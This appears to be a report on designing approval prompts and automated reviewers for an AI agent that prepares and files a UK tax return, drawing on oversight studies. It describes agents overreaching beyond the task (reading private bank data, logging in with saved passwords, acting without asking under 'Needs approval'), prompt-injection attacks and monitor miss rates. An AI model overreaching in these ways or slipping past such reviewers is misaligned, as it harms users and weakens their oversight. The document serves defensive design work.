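| Freelance expenses | £2,350 | £1,480 | 31 purchases |
| Freelance profit | £9,650 | £9,920 | Income less expenses |
| Bank interest | £180 | £165 | 2 accounts |
| Tax still to pay, before any advance payments | £1,930 | £1,984 | Calculation |

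Each item in the last column would open the documents or transactions behind the figure. Below the table, the screen would continue:

- "Your expenses rose by £870. The largest new item is £400 to a computer shop on 12 September 2025. We found no receipt. Was this for work?" ("Yes", "No, remove it", "Partly")
- "We left out 3 payments because they looked personal: £300 from L. Morgan, £150 from S. Reid and £90 from T. Evans. Were any of these for work?"
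- "Did you have any other income, such as cash, rent, another job or cryptocurrency?"
- "Refund: none due. This return contains no bank details."
- "The totals add up, and your pay matches your P60. We can't tell whether all your income is here."
- "By submitting, you declare to HMRC that this return is correct and complete to the best of your knowledge."

The choices at the bottom would be "Submit this return", "Change something" and "Save and decide later". The submit button should stay inactive until the taxpayer has answered the questions, and the screen should not fill in any answers beforehand.

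The screen lists the payments left out because participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to see what the agent hadn't found or used, as well as what it had. The list has to be short to be useful, so an ordinary program can first remove the 12 wage payments and any transfers between the taxpayer's own accounts.

The comparison with last year is easy to produce and read, but it shows changes, which aren't always errors. If the agent missed a £3,000 client payment and reported freelance income of £9,000, a taxpayer who earned £11,400 the year before would probably wonder why it had dropped. If last year's income had been £9,200, the £9,000 would look normal and the correct figure of £12,000 would look suspicious.

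The company could get a more independent check by asking the taxpayer to list their clients before it shows any figures. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think about the problem before they see the machine's answer. It would take a freelancer with a few clients about a minute, but someone with 60 small clients would find it tiresome. None of these studies tried it on tax returns.

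If a refund is due, the screen should show the account holder's name, the last four digits of the account number, whether the account has changed since last year, and where the agent got the number. An account number taken from an email or an invoice is suspect even if everything else on the return is right. In that case, the company should ask the taxpayer to type in the number before showing the agent's version.

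## Choosing which actions need a person

Every approval prompt costs the user time and sometimes stops a good action, so designers need a way to decide which prompts are worth having. A prompt is worth its cost when:

p × d × L > T + R

- p is the chance that the requested action is bad.
- d is the chance that the person refuses a bad request.
- L is the loss that a refusal prevents.
- T is the value of the person's time.
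- R is the expected cost of refusing good requests: the chance that the request is good, times the share of good requests that people refuse, times the cost of each refusal.

L covers only the harm that this refusal would prevent. A wrong entry in the draft return may cost the taxpayer £100, but the taxpayer can still correct it on the final screen, so a prompt when the agent writes the entry prevents much less than £100 of harm.

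### The rule applied to three requests

The table values the taxpayer's time at £20 an hour. Most of the other inputs are guesses.

| Request | p | d | L | Expected loss prevented | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch one more monthly statement from an agreed account | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | £1,000 | £0.005 | £0.15 |
| Upload a file to a new recipient | 1 in 200 | 50% | £1,000 | £2.50 | £0.46 |
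| Submit the return | 1 in 5 | 17% | £180 | £6.12 | £1.83 |

The late refusal rate of 5% and the early rate of 17% come from Anthropic's study of paid testers, and £180 is the largest penalty for carelessly omitting a £3,000 client payment. The cost of asking is based on assumed times of 16 seconds for the statement, 33 seconds for the upload and five minutes for the return. It also includes the assumed cost of people refusing 6% of good statement requests (at £1 each), 14% of good uploads and 10% of good returns (at £2 each).

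The guesses can be rough and still be useful. The statement prompt costs about 30 times what it saves, and would break even only if roughly one request in 330 were bad. The submission prompt saves more than it costs, even on the table's assumption that five people in six would miss the error.

People also disagree about what counts as a bad request. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and labelled 125 actions by a programming agent. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. A taxpayer who minds strangers seeing their spending should therefore be able to choose more approval prompts than the company's default.

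### How a needless prompt weakens the others

The rule so far treats d as fixed, but d falls as the number of prompts grows. If the taxpayer answers 54 prompts before the submission and d drops from 17% to 5%, the expected loss prevented by the submission prompt falls from £6.12 to £1.80, slightly less than the £1.83 it costs to ask. The earlier prompts have together reduced the value of the submission prompt by £4.32, or 8 pence each, and a designer should add that 8 pence to the cost of each earlier prompt.

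The 8 pence figure is rough because the decline in Anthropic's study may not apply to tax filing. But the hidden cost is more than half the visible cost, so leaving it out would make many useless prompts look harmless.

The simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* supports the same point. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the safest policy asked for approval of 64% of the 125 actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about all 125 let 57% through. When fatigue was left out and a missed catastrophe was counted as 50 times worse than a needless prompt, the best policy was to ask about almost everything.

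This result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it can't confirm that real people behave this way. The 64% isn't a target for a tax agent either, because about two thirds of the actions in the set were risky by design.

A company could measure d for its own customers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the user catches them. A tax company should do this only on a practice return, or with software that removes the planted error before anyone can file the return.

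### What current products offer

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a survey from May 2026, covers 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security plugins. It describes several ways to avoid asking a person to approve every call.

| Method | What settles later calls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Always allow" | One earlier yes | The list of allowed actions keeps growing |
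| Permission for the whole session | A yes at the start | It covers actions that nobody foresaw |
| Approval of a plan | A yes to an outline | The person sees little of each step |
| Sandbox (a closed environment for the agent) | The limits of the environment | Wrong settings leave the agent free to do damage |
| Risk-adaptive approval | An estimate of each action's risk | A poor estimate lets a dangerous action through |

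Sandboxing cut the number of approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%, according to an Anthropic report cited in the survey. Risk-adaptive approval also looks promising. One research prototype prevented every targeted attack in its tests with a 2% loss of usefulness, but none of the 21 products had adopted that design.

The survey calls the steady growth of an agent's permissions "scope creep" and found only two products that let users reduce those permissions later. A tax agent has little need for this feature because its access to the bank can expire after a day.

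As of April 2026, the survey found no product that automatically checked an agent's actions against the user's intent. That finding was out of date by August, because Anthropic had made an automated reviewer the default for most Claude Code plans.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June and found that the products tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking even when set to "Needs approval", and users could prevent this only by withdrawing access to the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

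These products change often, so the details may be out of date. A taxpayer who chooses "Needs approval" reasonably expects to be asked, and a company that lets a model answer some approval requests should make that clear in the setting's name.

### Approving a plan or a data source

A plan for the tax return might read: "Read the 2025/26 statements for two accounts, read your P60, draft the return, show it to you, and submit it only if you approve." One approval prompt would then cover 54 of the 55 calls.

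Approving a plan limits the agent only if software checks every tool call against the plan and blocks any call outside it. Such software would block a login to the payroll site, for example, if the plan didn't include one. When the plan is only text in a chat, the agent can depart from it without anyone noticing.

When a user approves each data source separately, the bank already enforces that consent through the access token, so another prompt for each statement would add almost no protection. But the consent covers only reading, so it doesn't limit what the agent later does with the statements.

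The taxpayer also can't tell from a plan whether the work is going well. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks partway through a task to minimise total time, including the time to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. In the study, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, once with checks along the way and once with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

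Intermediate checks save time by catching a mistake before the agent builds on it. A tax agent could usefully prompt the taxpayer to check its list of clients before it writes any freelance entries, since a missing client would affect income, profit and tax. But Zhou and colleagues set out to save time, so their results don't show whether these checks also stop overreach or attacks.

### Standing rules and fixed prohibitions

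A standing rule settles a type of request in advance. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) recommend that the software first block prohibited actions, then allow those on a low-risk list, and ask a person about the rest. Huang and Zhou sort actions by how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone can undo it.

For the tax return, the company could set these rules:

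- **Never:** use a saved password, change the account for a refund, or send bank statements anywhere except to the services named on the consent screen.
- **Allow:** read data within the agreed scope, calculate, and write entries in the draft.
- **Ask:** send a file to anyone else, or submit the return.

If the agent is prohibited from changing the refund account, the taxpayer can still enter a new one themselves. The prohibition does not become less reliable with repeated requests, because the software blocks every one.

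Prohibitions work best when they refer to something a program can check exactly, such as a web address or an account number. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools into categories such as "delete" and "send" so that a user's rules could apply to them. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered, and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have. A tax company has only a few dozen tools, so its staff can label each one by hand.

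Huang and Zhou also recommend restrictions on files, network access and spending to limit the damage from actions that the rules fail to stop. If the tax agent's computer can connect only to the bank, the model provider and the company's own server, hidden instructions can't make it send the statements to a stranger's website, and the taxpayer doesn't have to answer any prompts.

### When users write the rules

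Yan's August 2026 study also tested whether people could protect themselves with their own rules. One of its three groups was the 34 people who approved or refused every action. In another group, a model had already decided which actions to allow and which to pass to the person.

Before the assistant began, the last group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The software applied those rules and allowed any other action.

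| | Approve every action | Automated review first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Assistant read bank transactions | 12 of 34 | 18 of 44 | 17 of 35 |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

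The main reason is that participants mostly put off the decision until a prompt appeared. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The clearest missed opportunity was the rule for private data. Setting it to "never" would have blocked both of the assistant's attempts to read private data without stopping anything the task needed, but only 10 of the 35 participants did so. Another 23 chose "ask", and 15 of them then let the assistant read the bank transactions. Participants also approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They did this in 24 of the 56 cases where an "ask" rule prompted them about such an action.

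The study can't explain why people with "ask" rules approved so often. Those who objected most had probably chosen "never" and so didn't see the prompt, which would make the remaining people look more permissive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the table counts everyone in each group and the people who wrote rules still allowed more.

Yan also added people to the rules group after the random assignment had ended. The result was similar without them, with rules blocking 25 points less overreach than approval of every action did. The simulated day had no real consequences, and the four categories may have been too broad for people to give a firm answer. For example, "never spend money" would have stopped the assistant from booking a ride that the task required.

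This is a reason to give a tax agent specific rules with safe defaults. "Never read an account I haven't chosen" is easy to accept, but "never access private information" would stop the agent from working. Yan suggests showing people which actions an "ask" rule would refer to them, and proposing a narrower rule after they give several similar answers, though those answers may only reflect inattention.

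### Adding an automated reviewer

In Anthropic's study, the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the testers refused 143. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. Both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
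| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a refusal or a block were enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. Human approval therefore added little in this test. It would have stopped about one more command for every 176 dangerous ones, and people would also have had to answer all the prompts for safe commands.

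People refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, perhaps because the commands that got past the reviewer also looked less suspicious to people. The comparison is rough, with only six catches, but it is a reason not to calculate the combined strength of two layers as if their mistakes were independent.

Anthropic reports other results in the reviewer's favour:

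- **Real sessions.** Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review.
- **Planted attacks.** Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI safety, inserted attacks into records of real programming work. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it.
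- **Prompt injection.** None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the reviewer switched on.

None of these results comes close to proving that the reviewer would protect a taxpayer. In the real sessions, users chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In the prompt-injection test, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded even without the reviewer, so there were almost none left for it to stop. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the reviewer blocks safe commands, which is half of the information needed to apply the decision rule.

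### Which doubtful cases to pass on

An automated reviewer can block a doubtful action or ask the user about it. When the reviewer in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. The program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic also says the reviewer should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the user's systems.

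Asking a person can let through an action that the model was right to flag. In Yan's study, the model flagged all seven overreach actions for participants to review, and they approved 46% of them. Blocking every flagged action instead would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 actions the assistant needed.

A better test for involving a person is whether they know something the reviewer doesn't. If a tax agent tries to use a saved bank password, the taxpayer has nothing useful to add, so the software should block the attempt. If the agent wants to send the draft to an unfamiliar address, the taxpayer may know it belongs to their new adviser.

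*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes sending a case to a person when the monitor's record is incomplete and telling them what is missing. Blocking every uncertain action instead stops more legitimate work when the record has gaps. One agent under that policy completed 83.3% of its legitimate tasks with a complete record, but 76.7% when part of it was missing. The tax agent's prompt could read, "We couldn't check the second sheet of this file. It may contain your bank transactions."

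### Why submission still needs the taxpayer

The 943 commands are poor evidence that the taxpayer adds little to the submission of a return. Anthropic's testers had to recognise a command that was dangerous on its face, and the reviewer also had the information it needed to recognise it. A return that omits £3,000 in cash looks normal, and no reviewer can find the omission from the bank statements because the payment isn't in them.

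The May survey argues more generally that some decisions depend on facts about the user that are missing from the instructions and that a more capable model can't supply. It cites research in which letting agents ask for clarification raised their success rate on programming tasks by up to 74%.

Besides catching bad requests, the submission prompt therefore lets the taxpayer supply details the agent lacked, such as a client it had no information about or the purpose of a £400 purchase, and make the declaration the law requires. The decision rule omits these two additional benefits, so it understates the prompt's value. Even for programming, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

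Before the submission, an automated reviewer can still compare the pay with the P60, detect a change to the refund account and stop an attempt to file early. However, its approval shouldn't count as the taxpayer's.

### Four designs for the 55-call return

These designs cover the main choices:

- **55 plain prompts.** The agent asks before every call, with a short description. At 16.3 seconds each, this takes about 15 minutes.
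- **Four detailed prompts.** The taxpayer agrees to the bank data, the pay data and the connection to HMRC, then approves the finished return. At 33.2 seconds each, this takes a little over two minutes.
- **One approval at the start.** The taxpayer approves the whole job in about half a minute, and the agent files the return by itself.
- **A hybrid.** The taxpayer answers the four detailed prompts, while fixed prohibitions and an automated reviewer cover the other calls. One doubtful case reaches the taxpayer, for a total of just under three minutes.

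The times come from volunteers who judged requests about email, documents and purchases, so they are only a rough guide to how long tax requests take. Reading a finished return takes longer than 33 seconds. If reading it takes five minutes, the four-prompt design and the hybrid each take about seven minutes, and the 55-prompt design takes about 20.

| What goes wrong | 55 plain prompts | Four detailed prompts | One approval at the start | Hybrid |
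|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent logs in to payroll with a saved password | A prompt appears, but it's easy to miss among the others | Nobody sees it | Nobody sees it | A prohibition blocks it |
| A spreadsheet for the adviser contains hidden statements | The prompt shows only the file name | Nobody sees it | Nobody sees it | The reviewer may catch it and ask |
| The return omits a client payment | Prompts show the entries, but not what is missing | The final screen may reveal it | Nobody sees it | The final screen may reveal it |
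| The refund account changes after approval | The agent may file the changed return | The service refuses the changed return | The agent files it | The service refuses the changed return |
| A thief has the taxpayer's phone and can pass its checks | The thief approves | The thief approves | The thief approves | The thief approves |

The hybrid is the best of the four. It takes the taxpayer about as long as the four-prompt design and also covers the calls between consent and submission, which the four prompts don't cover. But it costs the company more to build, and its protection against the hidden statements depends on a reviewer that can miss them. A small company that can't build a good reviewer could use the four detailed prompts with a few strict prohibitions and get most of the benefit.

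A single approval at the start is the only design to rule out entirely, because the taxpayer would be approving figures that don't exist yet. The design with 55 prompts includes prompts before the payroll login and the upload, but presents them in the way people are least likely to notice.

### The case for more prompts

The law is one reason to ask a person for approval. The legal declaration concerns only the finished return, though a company might feel safer with a recorded approval for each of the 55 calls, especially if HMRC later questions the return. Data protection law may require a clear choice about sharing data, which consent for each source already provides.

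Accountability is a better reason to require approval, since a person who approved an action can explain it afterwards. A good log provides much of that accountability without interrupting anyone. It records every call and the rule that allowed it, and fifty-five hurried approvals would add little to that record.

The decision rule is hardest to defend when losses are rare and large. Multiplying a small chance by a large loss may give an expected loss of a few pence, but a household that loses its savings can't average that loss over thousands of other households. A household might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid the risk, as people do when they buy insurance.

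This is a good reason for stronger precautions against such losses, but a prompt with a 5% chance of working offers little protection. A read-only bank token prevents the agent from making payments at all. If the agent needs a dangerous power, the taxpayer should see a detailed prompt and verify their identity again, and should see few other prompts beforehand.

### The case for fewer prompts

If automated reviewers catch far more dangerous commands than people do, a company might also drop the consent prompts and let an automated reviewer control what the agent may read. This would save the taxpayer a minute or two, and nobody would click through consent screens without reading them.

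The evidence doesn't support going that far, because it comes mostly from the company that sells the reviewer and concerns programming. A reviewer also can't decide whether someone is willing to show a tax company a year of medical payments, because that depends on what the person wants. Relying on one reviewer for every customer adds another risk, since an attack that reliably fools it could affect thousands of returns on the same day, whereas a careless taxpayer endangers only one.

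Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether approvals work. Yan's participants felt in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least overreach. A company that surveyed its customers could easily conclude that its approvals worked well even if they didn't.

Some approval prompts can become notices. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A tax agent might tell the taxpayer that it is about to reclassify 12 purchases, then proceed unless they object. This is fine for changes to a draft but should never be used for submission, because a taxpayer who misses the notice hasn't declared anything.

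### When the approval itself is a barrier

Some people can't easily use the strongest approvals, including those without their own phone and those who can't use a fingerprint or face check. A blind taxpayer using a screen reader to review a return can't glance across a table to compare two years, and a long page is difficult for someone with dyslexia, poor concentration or limited English.

For these users, the time T is higher and the detection rate d may be lower on the same screen. Detailed screens are demanding even for people without such difficulties. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, participants rated the workload of the most detailed screen at 43 out of 100 and that of the short description at 27.

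If the company applied the decision rule mechanically, it might conclude that these customers should get fewer approvals. That would be unfair and unsafe, because they need protection from a wrong return as much as anyone else. The company should make the approval easier instead:

- Ask one question per page, in plain language, and save each answer.
- Write comparisons as sentences, such as "Your expenses rose by £870", so a screen reader can read them in order.
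- Let people approve on a computer with a physical security key instead of a phone.
- Allow days for an answer, and don't discard earlier answers when a session expires.
- Offer a printed copy, or a phone call with a member of staff who reads out the return.

A phone call needs its own identity check, because a thief could also request the call. It also costs the company several pounds in staff time, which is reasonable for one return a year but absurd for 55 calls.

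Some taxpayers will want a relative or adviser to help them review the return. The helper should have their own authorised access, so that the record shows who did what and nobody has to share a password. If the taxpayer can't review the return even with help, someone with legal authority to act for them has to approve it, and the company shouldn't let the agent do so instead.
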